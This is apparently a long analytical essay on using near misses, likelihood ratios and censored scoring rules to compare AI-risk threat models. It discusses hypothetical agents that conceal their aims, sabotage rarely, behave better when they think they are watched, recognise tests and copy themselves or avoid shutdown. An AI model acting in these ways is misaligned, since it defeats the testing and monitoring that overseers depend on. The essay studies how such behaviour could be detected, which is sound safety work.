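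When trials are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add up. The average logarithm per trial, assuming that one of the models is true, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If B is true, it is

D(B‖A) = ∫ f_B(x) ln[f_B(x)/f_A(x)] dx.

The unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions and positive otherwise. For two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, the integral equals half the squared distance between the means, which here is 0.125 nats per trial. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) also covers the version for yes-or-no outcomes, which has only two terms, one for failures and one for clean trials:

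0.00621 × ln(0.00621/0.00135) + 0.99379 × ln(0.99379/0.99865) = 0.0046 nats per trial.

Shifting the odds twentyfold takes ln 20, or about 3 nats, of evidence. If model B is true, testers who record every score need about 24 trials on average to collect that much, and testers who record only failures need about 650. In 650 trials, model B predicts about four failures and model A about one. If model A is true, testers who record every score still need about 24 trials, but those who record only failures need about 1,070, because nearly all their evidence then comes from trials without a failure.

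Results can vary widely around these averages. If B is true, 24 scored trials still have an 11% chance of favouring A. Testers need about 85 scored trials for a 95% chance of reaching odds of 20 to 1. The binary count is less reliable even with 650 yes-or-no trials, which have a 23% chance of favouring A.

Testers can get most of the benefit without exact scores. If they sort attempts into four classes, with boundaries at 1, 2 and 3, they need about 39 trials. An incident team could do this by labelling each event as routine, a minor near miss, a serious near miss or a failure. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a guide for medical researchers, likewise recommends several categories over two.

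### The data-processing inequality

The binary count would do no better than the exact scores if the numbers in the example were different. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that no way of processing a measurement can increase the divergence between two models. Let X be the score and T any rule that converts it into something else. Then

D(B_T(X)‖A_T(X)) ≤ D(B_X‖A_X),

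where the subscripts show whether the models are predicting the converted result or the original score. In a binary count, T turns every score above the cut-off into a 1 and every other score into a 0. *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (2026) derives this yes-or-no case, and *f-divergences and their applications in lossy compression and bounding generalization error* (2022) states the inequality for a whole family of divergences, of which Kullback-Leibler is one.

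Recording only whether failure happened loses evidence because it averages over different scores. The likelihood ratio for a clean trial is the average of the ratios for all scores below 3, weighted by how often model A produces each score. A score of −1 favours A and a score of 2.9 favours B, so they largely cancel out when a binary count records both as clean trials. The count loses nothing only if all scores on the same side of the cut-off have the same likelihood ratio.

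The inequality holds on average, but in a single trial, knowing only that a failure occurred can give stronger evidence than knowing the score. A score just above 3 has a likelihood ratio of 4.0, but someone who knew only that a failure had occurred would use 4.6, because that figure also allows for failures with much higher scores. The inequality also assumes that both models are fully specified and that the score determines whether a failure occurred. In disputes over AI risk, one of these assumptions is often false.

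### Cut-offs far from the mean

Forecasters often have no pair of exact models to compare and just want to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores are normal with a known standard deviation, and failure lies c standard deviations above the mean. The efficiency of a yes-or-no record is the share of the information about the mean that it keeps:

efficiency = φ(c)² / (Φ(c) × [1 − Φ(c)]).

Here φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off, and Φ(c) is the probability of a score below it. The height shows how much the failure rate changes when the mean moves slightly. The denominator is the variance of a single yes-or-no result. When the cut-off is far from the mean, a small shift in the mean barely changes the number of failures, so a tester needs many trials to detect it.

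| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the mean | Failure rate | Efficiency | Yes-or-no trials that match 100 exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 160 |
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 230 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13% | 760 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.5% | 6,900 |

The binary count kept 3.7% of the evidence in the example with models A and B. This is more than the 1.5% in the last row because the cut-off is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean if B is true, and the efficiency at that distance is 5%.

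Medical statisticians call reducing a measurement to yes or no "dichotomising", and have criticised it for decades. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* credits Cohen with showing in 1983 that splitting a normal variable in two weakens its measured correlation with other variables, and weakens it more the further the split is from the mean. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) reports the same pattern in simulated maps of disease. Medical researchers often split patients near the middle of the range, where a yes-or-no record keeps more than half the information. Catastrophic AI failures would be far out in the tail, so a forecaster who only counts them loses much more of it.

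The loss shows up in real trials too. In *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, Erik van Zwet (2026) describes a study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised medical trials, 66% of which had a yes-or-no outcome. The yes-or-no trials were larger on average than those with numerical outcomes, but had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The researchers running them had apparently recruited more patients to make up for the weaker measure, but not enough. The comparison is only a rough guide to the loss, since some outcomes, such as death, have no obvious graded version, and trials that study them may differ in other ways.

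A commenter on van Zwet's post argued that having to make a yes-or-no decision, a common defence of dichotomising, doesn't justify recording only yes-or-no data. A track coach has to decide whether to select a runner, but still times the race with an ordinary stopwatch. An AI company faces the same kind of decision when it judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

Another commenter, Mathias, pointed out that a yes-or-no record can sometimes detect a difference that a comparison of averages misses. Suppose two agents both average 0, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other a standard deviation of 2. With the failure cut-off at 3, the steadier agent fails 0.13% of the time and the erratic one 6.7%. Comparing averages misses this fiftyfold difference, but the full set of scores reveals it. If the scores come from the erratic agent, shifting the odds 20 to 1 in favor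 of that agent takes about 4 exact scores or about 15 yes-or-no results. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it applies to the whole distribution of scores. A company that publishes only the average number of steps its agent completed has also processed the data, and may have discarded the information about spread that matters for predicting failure.

AI developers have tested switching from pass-or-fail to graded scores on ordinary benchmarks. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the usual scores with the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, measured in bits per byte of text. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores across a set of models by how much one model's score varied near the end of training. Using the graded score raised this signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. They also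 ranked 25 small models, each trained on a different collection of text, and compared that ranking with the ranking of larger models trained on the same collections. The two rankings agreed on 68% of pairs with the usual MBPP score and 95% with the graded score.

The graded score ranked models at least as well on most benchmarks, but it was less dependable for forecasting. Heineman and colleagues also used small models to predict how a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would score. Using the graded score reduced the prediction error on 73% of the 30 benchmarks but raised it sharply on some, such as the reading test SQuAD, where it went from 7.6% to 27.8%. The researchers could check predictions of both kinds of score against the large model's actual results, but forecasters of catastrophic AI failures have no such results to check against.

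### When only the last barrier is in dispute

Recording how close events came to failure adds no evidence when rival models make the same predictions about closeness and differ only on the final step. Suppose an agent that has taken over most of a company's network can destroy the backups only if a staff member approves its request. Both models predict that 2% of attempts will reach that stage. One predicts that staff will wrongly approve 1% of these requests, and the other predicts 10%. The predicted failure rates are then 0.02% and 0.2%.

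The two models make the same predictions about how many attempts will reach step 5, step 20 or the request itself, so the likelihood ratio for the step counts is 1 however many attempts the testers run. If the share of attempts that reach the request doubled from one year to the next, both models' forecasts of failure would double, and the change would not favor either model.

The evidence from each attempt is the sum of two parts:

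evidence per attempt = evidence from how far it got + (chance of reaching the barrier × evidence from what happens there).

The first part is zero here. If staff really approve 10% of requests, each request gives 0.144 nats of evidence on average. Only one attempt in fifty produces a request, so the average attempt gives 0.0029 nats, and it takes about 1,040 attempts to shift the odds twentyfold. Someone who recorded only failures would need about 1,070. The detailed record saves about 30 attempts because, among attempts without a failure, it separates those in which staff refused a request from those in which the agent never made one.

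A tester who sent the request straight to the staff could get the same evidence from about 21 requests. This works only if the test resembles a real attempt. Staff may be more careful if they know a test is under way, and an agent that has spent hours inside the network might write a more convincing request than the tester.

This case is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The number of steps completed does not determine whether staff approve the request, so a record of failures is not a simplified version of the step count. On average, a record of both provides at least as much evidence as a record of either one. Testers should therefore keep counting failures even when they have a good proximity measure.

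### When the best-fitting model is wrong about failures

The calculations so far have assumed that one of the rival models is true. In practice both will be wrong somewhere, and a comparison based on exact scores will favour the model that is less wrong about the most common events. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that ordinary events typically dominate standard forecast evaluations.

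*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (De Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes there are one silver, four orange and one blue, while Pam believes there are two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's beliefs are closer to the truth overall as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, because she is right about the blue balls, and blue comes up half the time. But Jim is exactly right about his chance of winning, which Pam overestimates by a factor of two.

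The same thing can happen with an agent's scores. Suppose 99% of attempts follow model A, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the other 1%, the agent happens to find a shortcut and its scores centre on 4. The true failure rate is then 0.97%. Model A leaves out the shortcut, so it still predicts 0.13%, about a seventh of the true rate. Model C also leaves out the shortcut, but its mean of 0.67 happens to give a failure rate of 0.99%, which is almost exactly right.

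A forecaster who compares the models on every exact score will favour model A by 20 to 1 after about 15 trials, and will be badly wrong about the danger. The exact scores carry more evidence than the binary count, but most of it is about ordinary attempts. An attempt with a score of 4 multiplies the odds of C by 12, but such attempts are rare. Each ordinary attempt multiplies the odds of C by 0.8 on average, and there are 99 ordinary attempts for every shortcut. A forecaster who uses only the binary count will correctly favour model C, but will need about 275 trials to reach 20 to 1.

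Some researchers think simple records are safer when failures are scarce. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a 2026 study of patients in coronary care, accepts that cut-offs lose information but defends them for small datasets with few bad outcomes, where a graded model may need assumptions that the data can't support. In the shortcut example, the harmful assumption is that one bell curve describes both ordinary attempts and failures.

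The same assumption can make an estimate of the failure rate look more precise than it is. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* describes a method for calculating the share of cases beyond a cut-off from the mean and standard deviation of all the measurements, with no loss of precision. The method works if the analyst has the right curve. If the analyst fits a normal curve to scores that include rare shortcuts, more data will make the estimate more precise without making it right. Extreme value theory avoids part of this problem by fitting a curve only to the largest observations.

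### Censored likelihood

A compromise is to use exact scores only in the region that matters. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, proposed a method of this kind called censored likelihood. The analyst chooses a threshold r and gives a model the following score for each observation x:

- ln f(x) if x is above r, where f is the height of the model's curve;
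- ln F(r) if x is at or below r, where F(r) is the total probability that the model gives to that whole range.

Describing ordinary events in detail therefore doesn't improve a model's score, but the model still has to predict how common they are. The method fails without the second line. Diks and colleagues found that earlier methods, which gave more weight to observations in the tail, favoured whichever model put more probability there, so a model that predicted constant disaster would have scored well.

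Another method, conditional likelihood, scores each model only on how well it predicts the pattern of observations above the threshold. De Punder and colleagues point out that this ignores the probability of landing above the threshold. Two models with predicted failure rates of 0.1% and 1% would get the same score if their curves had the same shape in the tail, even though forecasters of AI risk usually disagree about that rate.

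The table shows the effect of censored likelihood in the two examples. The middle column compares models A and B when B is true, and the right-hand column compares models A and C when the agent sometimes finds a shortcut. Each entry gives the model the evidence favours and the average number of trials needed to reach odds of 20 to 1.

| Exact scores that the analyst uses | A against B | A against C, with shortcuts |
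|---|---|---|
| All of them | B, 24 trials | A, 15 trials |
| Only those above 2 | B, 100 trials | A, 190 trials |
| Only those above 3 | B, 640 trials | C, 180 trials |
| None (binary count) | B, 650 trials | C, 275 trials |

When the models are sound, as in the middle column, censoring greatly increases the number of trials needed. Recording exact scores above 3, which show how severe each failure was, saves only about ten trials compared with a simple count. Lowering the threshold to 2 adds the serious near misses and cuts the number of trials from 640 to 100. In this example, near misses provide far more evidence than the severity of the failures.

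In the right-hand column, the result depends on the threshold. Model C is right about failures but wrong about near misses, since it predicts that 9.2% of attempts will score above 2 when the true figure is 3.2%. With the threshold at 2, that error outweighs its accuracy about failures, and the evidence favours model A. The right threshold depends on whether the forecaster wants a model of near misses or of failures, and on how low the threshold must be to include enough observations, so the forecaster can't choose it from the two models' scores alone.

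Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, doubt that focusing on the tail helps much. They cite the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which shows that if one of two models is exactly right, no test can beat the likelihood ratio on the complete data. In their simulations, a test on all the data detected the right model much more often than tests that concentrated on extreme values. De Punder and colleagues proved that if the question is only which model is right inside one region, and neither has to be right outside it, the best possible test uses the censored likelihood ratio. The two results are compatible, and the choice between the methods depends on how much a forecaster trusts the models to describe ordinary events.

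Censored likelihood can also favour the worse model when the threshold is very high. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 observations from a distribution in which extreme values were fairly common. They compared a normal curve, which makes extremes very rare, with an equal mixture of the normal curve and the true distribution. The mixture was closer to the truth, but as they raised the threshold, the censored test favoured it less often and the normal curve more often. When no observations exceed the threshold, only the predicted probability of the tail affects the score, and the model that gives it the lower probability scores better. A clean safety record poses the same problem because it always favours the more optimistic model, at least slightly.

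Analysts can avoid the worst of this loss by setting the threshold low enough. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses censored likelihood to judge each tail of a forecast separately, with thresholds set so that each tail contains enough outcomes to evaluate. For AI tests, that would usually mean including near misses as well as failures. Censored likelihood is also a proper scoring rule, which means it rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, so it can be used to score people's forecasts as well as models.

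Forecasters can also check each model against the data without comparing it to a rival. Model A predicts a score above 4 about three times in 100,000 attempts. When the agent sometimes finds a shortcut, such scores occur about once in 200. A single score above 4 in the first few hundred attempts would be good evidence that model A is wrong about the tail, even while the comparison with model C strongly favours model A.

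Analysts have to fix the threshold before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, in the shortcut example, an analyst could choose 2 to defend model A or 3 to defend model C. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* warns medical researchers that picking whichever threshold gives the most convincing result carries a high risk of a false finding and exaggerates the difference between groups.

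## What rival threat models predict about near misses

Most threat models are described in words and don't give the probabilities that a likelihood ratio requires. Someone who believes that company defences will keep stopping AI agents may never have worked out how many near misses to expect, or how far each would get. If two people who disagree work this out, they may find that their predictions are the same, in which case no number of near misses will settle their disagreement.

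### Four explanations of a clean record

Suppose AI agents work inside thousands of company networks for several years and none causes a catastrophe. The skill account attributes this to the agents' lack of skill, and the defence account to the alarms and staff that stop them. At least two other explanations are possible. On the erratic account, agents often misbehave, but at random, so their mistakes are mostly small and don't add up to a sustained attack. On the concealment account, a capable agent has aims its makers would not accept, and hides them because it expects people to stop it if it acts too early.

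| Explanation | Partial success in tests | Near misses in real use | Change in both as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents lack the skill | Low scores even on undefended networks | Few and shallow, because agents fail before any safeguard has to act | Scores rise, and near misses become more common and get further |
| Defences hold | High scores on undefended networks, low scores on defended ones | Common, and ended by the same few safeguards | Undefended scores rise, and near misses multiply but still end at the same safeguards |
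| Misbehaviour is erratic and mostly small | Results differ widely between attempts at the same task | Common, minor and of many unrelated kinds | Fewer errors on any given task, but longer tasks leave more room for them |
| A capable agent conceals its aims | Good behaviour, and perhaps deliberately low scores, when the agent suspects a test | Few, as with a safe agent | Little change, or a fall, until an agent acts on its aims |

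More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and different ones may hold for different agents.

The number of near misses is a poor guide to which threat model is right. If it doubled next year, people who hold the skill, defence and erratic accounts could all say they had expected it. How near misses end is more informative. Suppose the skill account predicts that alarms or staff will end 30% of break-ins, the defence account predicts 80%, and in the rest the agent gets stuck by itself. If alarms or staff end 14 of the next 20, the likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.3)¹⁴ × (0.2/0.7)⁶, or about 500 to 1 in favour of the defence account. The total of 20 would not change this ratio if both accounts had predicted it.

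Even a record of how each break-in ended can mislead, because when staff remove an agent at step 10, nobody learns whether it would have got stuck at step 11 anyway. Investigators could find out by letting the same agent continue from step 10 in a copy of the network with no defenders.

For hacking, tests have weakened the skill account, since the strongest agents of 2026 can take over test networks that nobody is watching. The other three explanations are consistent with these results, because none of them implies that a capable agent must fail on such a network.

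### Erratic and consistent errors

An agent that steadily pursues an unwanted goal should go wrong in the same way each time it meets the same situation, whereas an erratic agent should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which pattern fits current models by giving them the same tasks many times over. They split each model's average error into two parts:

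error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that always makes the same mistake, to 1, for a model whose mistakes have no common direction.

In their coding test, each task comes with a set of small checks that the model's code either passes or fails. If the code passes a check in a share p of the runs, the error on that check is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). If the code fails a check in all 30 runs, the error is all bias. If it passes in 15, the error is 0.5, half of it bias and half variance.

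Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The questions tested science and general knowledge, coding (500 tasks), and attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt at one question about disconnection, which the researchers chose because the answers varied so much.

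The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so to check whether difficulty explained this, the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

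The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions consistency stayed level or fell, and the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned the correct target before they could reach it reliably.

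Averaging several answers also helped. The researchers collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. An agent working on a real network can rarely do this, because it can't repeat an action such as deleting a database and average the outcomes.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which would favour the erratic account. But they expect bias to dominate in models whose training rewards the wrong thing. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

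RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error due to variance is a poor guide to danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, yet it would hardly ever make a mistake. RobertM also points out that in Gemma 3, another family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions. The small models in the step-by-step experiment missed their target because they were unable to reach it, not because they had a different target.

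In the comments on the post, one of the researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein, another researcher, agreed that the results on size were complex but said the result on length was extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

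RobertM's most relevant complaint is that the study assumes away models that deceive people about their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about a particular outcome that nobody wanted. This is right for a model that usually acts on its aims, but not for one that rarely does. In the coding test, the share of error that counts as variance on a single check is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which is simply p, the pass rate. If a model sabotages one run in a hundred, in exactly the same way each time, 99% of its error on that check counts as variance, the same share as for a model that slips at random in one run in a hundred.

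Researchers could tell triggered sabotage from erratic failure if they knew the trigger. They could separate the runs with the trigger from those without it, and the sabotage would appear as nearly pure bias in the first group. Investigators of a real near miss can do something similar by restarting the agent 30 times from the moment before it went wrong. If it attacks the same system in 28 of the restarts, erratic behavior is a poor explanation. If it does so once, the cause could be chance or a trigger missing from most of the restarts.

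### When a quiet year reveals nothing about concealment

An agent that conceals its aims is hard to detect from near misses because it has a reason to produce as few as a safe agent does. Suppose a company expects 10 near misses a year from an accident-prone system, 2 from a safe one and 2 from one that conceals its aims. If near misses are independent, the probability of seeing k of them when the expected number is λ follows the Poisson distribution:

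P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The company sees 2 near misses. The probability of seeing 2 is 27% if the system is safe and 0.23% if it is accident-prone, so the likelihood ratio is about 119 to 1 in favour of the safe system. The concealing system is favoured over the accident-prone one by the same ratio. The ratio between the safe and concealing systems is exactly 1, and it will still be 1 after ten quiet years.

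A quiet year can make concealment more probable. Suppose the company initially gives a 90% chance to an accident-prone system, 9% to a safe one and 1% to a concealing one. After a year with only 2 near misses, it should change those chances to 7%, 84% and 9%. Safety is still nine times as probable as concealment, but both are more probable than before because an accident-prone system is now much less probable. The company should therefore worry much less about accidents but more about concealment.

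Recording how far each near miss got would not help if the concealing agent also imitates how far a safe agent's near misses get. Testers need a situation in which the two would behave differently, and one way to create it is to vary whether the agent believes it is being watched. Suppose a safe agent misbehaves in 1% of trials whether or not it thinks it is watched, while a concealing agent misbehaves in 1% when it thinks it is watched and 10% when it thinks it is alone. If testers convince the agent that it is alone in 50 trials and it misbehaves in 5 of them, that result is about 1,400 times as likely from a concealing agent as from a safe one. If it behaves well in all 50, that result is (0.99/0.90)⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely from a safe agent.

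These figures assume that the pretence of not watching the agent always works. A concealing agent may sometimes see through the pretence and behave as though watched. The table shows how many trials without misbehaviour it would then take to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of safety.

| Share of trials in which a concealing agent sees through the pretence | Clean trials needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
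| None | about 32 |
| Half | about 65 |
| Nine in ten | about 330 |
| All | no number is enough |

Nobody knows which row applies to the best current models, but the evidence from 2026 makes it hard to assume that the top row does. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so GPT-6 Astra's clean record in OpenAI's simulations could mean that it is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol or just better at recognising a simulation. Monitoring real use has a similar weakness, because an agent that can tell which of its actions people review could behave differently in the rest.

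Finding misbehaviour only when an agent thinks it is alone is stronger evidence than finding none. But testers must change only the agent's belief about who is watching. If the watched trials also include a reminder of the rules, even an honest agent might behave better in them just because of the reminder.

### What 22 forecasters expected to change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran one of the most systematic attempts to find observations that would shift the views of people who disagree about AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier tournament, specialists and superforecasters (generalists with outstanding forecasting records) barely influenced each other in four months of discussion. Some critics thought the participants had not engaged enough with each other's arguments,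 so FRI organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this collaboration.

In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 people who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously, not to the sceptics' arguments.

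Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each crux, a participant estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The organisers then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the crux did not happen.

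They then scored each crux by how much a person expected to learn from it. If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe, the value of information is

P(C) × D(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C)‖P(U)),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here between a person's new forecast and the old one. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of some crux at 35%. She would move to 28% if it happened and 15.7% if it did not. The formula gives 0.0104 nats. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.50 nats to her, so the crux is worth about 2% of the maximum. This was typical of the better cruxes for the concerned group. When each participant picked the single crux that was most informative for them, the median was 5% of the maximum for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

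The table gives the median answers to four of the questions. Before conditioning on anything, the medians were about 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: chance of catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: chance of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
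| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

The two disasters are the closest thing in the table to a serious near miss. They would raise the median sceptic's forecast thirteenfold, but the sceptics thought them so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

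A crux can be informative for both people without narrowing their disagreement, so the organisers also calculated a value of discrimination, which measures how much a pair can expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink. The best crux was the one about copying, resources and shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants under aliases: Blake, a sceptic whose forecast was 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant whose forecast was 22.9%. A yes would raise Yael's forecast to 30.5% and barely change Blake's, so the gap would grow from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3. A no would lower Yael's forecast to 19.4% and shrink the gap to 19.2 points.

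Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, which the organisers combined into a compromise of 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. The published figure is 21.48, apparently because the organisers measured the narrowing on a logarithmic scale, where it is 5.35%, and applied that percentage to the original gap. Either way, the best crux resolving by 2030 was expected to remove only about one point of a 23-point disagreement.

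Even this small narrowing depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the crux is. Using Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because people with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to lower their forecasts on average. Using Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. If they had both given the crux the same probability, they could not have expected it to reduce the gap at all, however strongly Yael would have reacted to the answer.

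### Would graded cruxes have done better?

Most of FRI's cruxes were yes-or-no questions, and participants could imagine very different events that would count as a yes. One sceptic pointed out that the answer to whether an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown might be "Yes, but only barely". Rosenberg and colleagues add that someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system resisting powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture one that only technically meets the criteria. A graded crux could measure how long a system stayed active while skilled engineers tried to shut it down, or how many steps of the copying process it completed without help.

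Suppose Yael had divided her forecast into four grades. The figures are invented, but they average to her actual yes and no forecasts.

| What evaluators find by 2030 | Yael's chance of the finding | Her chance of catastrophe if they find it |
|---|---|---|
| Little sign of the abilities | 40% | 17% |
| Partial abilities (still a no) | 28.5% | 22.8% |
| The full set, but only barely | 21.5% | 26% |
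| The full set, clearly | 10% | 40.2% |

Yael expects to gain 0.0073 nats of information from the yes-or-no crux, or 1.4% of the maximum, and 0.0122 nats, or 2.3%, from the graded crux. By the data-processing inequality, grading can never reduce the information a person expects to gain, as long as the grades determine the yes-or-no answer. But it can increase disagreement by revealing differences that a plain no would hide. For example, Yael might see a partial result as a warning, while Blake might see it as proof that evaluators catch problems early.

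Grading would also not remove the biggest obstacles. The sceptics' initial forecasts were so low that no evidence could be expected to move them far. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%. The abilities of AI systems in 2030 may also reveal little about the following 70 years. FRI's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), notes that if one question could close most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

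Graded cruxes would therefore probably have been somewhat better, but they would not have closed the gap. They should help more with forecasts of nearer, more specific failures, such as an AI agent taking over a company's network by 2028. With such failures, each near miss is a partial instance of the failure, and both sides can expect to see enough of them to learn something.

### Turning a verbal account into a numerical prediction

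People who hold a threat model can make it testable by naming a measure, stating how likely they think each range of results is, and recording this before anyone has the data.

The measure has to be specific enough that both sides would get the same number. "Agents will get further into real networks" is too vague. A better measure would be how many of the 32 steps in a copy of The Last Ones, with alarms and a security team, the strongest public model completes on average over 50 attempts in December 2027. It should also specify the token limit and the agent's instructions, since both affect how far an agent gets.

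Each side then gives a few quantiles, which are values that the result has a stated chance of falling below. This is easier than drawing a whole probability curve. Advocates of the skill account and the defence account might answer as follows.

| Chance that the average is below the value | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill account | 8 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 30 |
| Defence account | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 17 |

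An analyst can turn quantiles into a likelihood ratio by spreading the probability evenly between neighbouring values. Suppose the agents average 22 steps. Under the skill account, the range from 19 to 24 had a 25% chance, or 5% per step. Under the defence account, the last 5% was spread over the range from 17 to 32, or 0.33% per step, so the result favours the skill account by 15 to 1. An average of 6 steps would favour the defence account by 20 to 1, while an average of 12 would hardly distinguish them, at 1.2 to 1. The two sides can calculate these ratios beforehand and look for another measure if most plausible results would be uninformative.

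Advocates have to record their quantiles before the data arrive because a verbal account can be adjusted afterwards to fit the result. If the average turned out to be 22 steps, an advocate of the defence account could say that the security team was too small. That may be true, but the advocate should have specified the team size in advance or given wider quantiles to allow for not knowing it.

Scientists who study consciousness have met a similar difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports on one experiment in an adversarial collaboration between advocates of rival theories. It explains that a theory may need extra assumptions to predict the result of an experiment designed for another theory, so its advocates have little confidence in the prediction. It adds that researchers who look for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can end up testing something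 peripheral to all of them. For AI risk, the number of steps on a defended network is central to the skill and defence accounts but peripheral to the concealment account, so advocates of the concealment account would do better to give quantiles for the difference between watched and unwatched trials.

Some people doubt that single probabilities suit AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. It gives the example of a six-sided die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, and choosing one number would hide that range.

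Advocates who are unsure of a quantile can give a range for it. Suppose the advocate of the defence account can say only that the 95% value lies between 14 and 20 steps. An average of 22 would then favour the skill account by between 12 to 1 and 18 to 1, so the uncertainty would make little difference to the conclusion.

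## Estimating the chance of failure from the most extreme near misses

Forecasters can compare threat models by how far near misses get, but someone deciding whether to deploy an AI agent also needs to know how often a near miss will turn into a failure. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, can estimate this before any failure has happened. Researchers have long used it for weather, floods and financial losses, and more recently to predict road crashes from near-crashes.

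### From near misses to a failure rate

The analyst first chooses a proximity measure with a known failure point. Suppose AI agents sometimes encrypt some of a company's files before someone stops them, and the forecast defines failure as 10% of the files being encrypted. The share of files encrypted is a suitable measure because it measures distance to failure, unlike the number of steps completed on The Last Ones.

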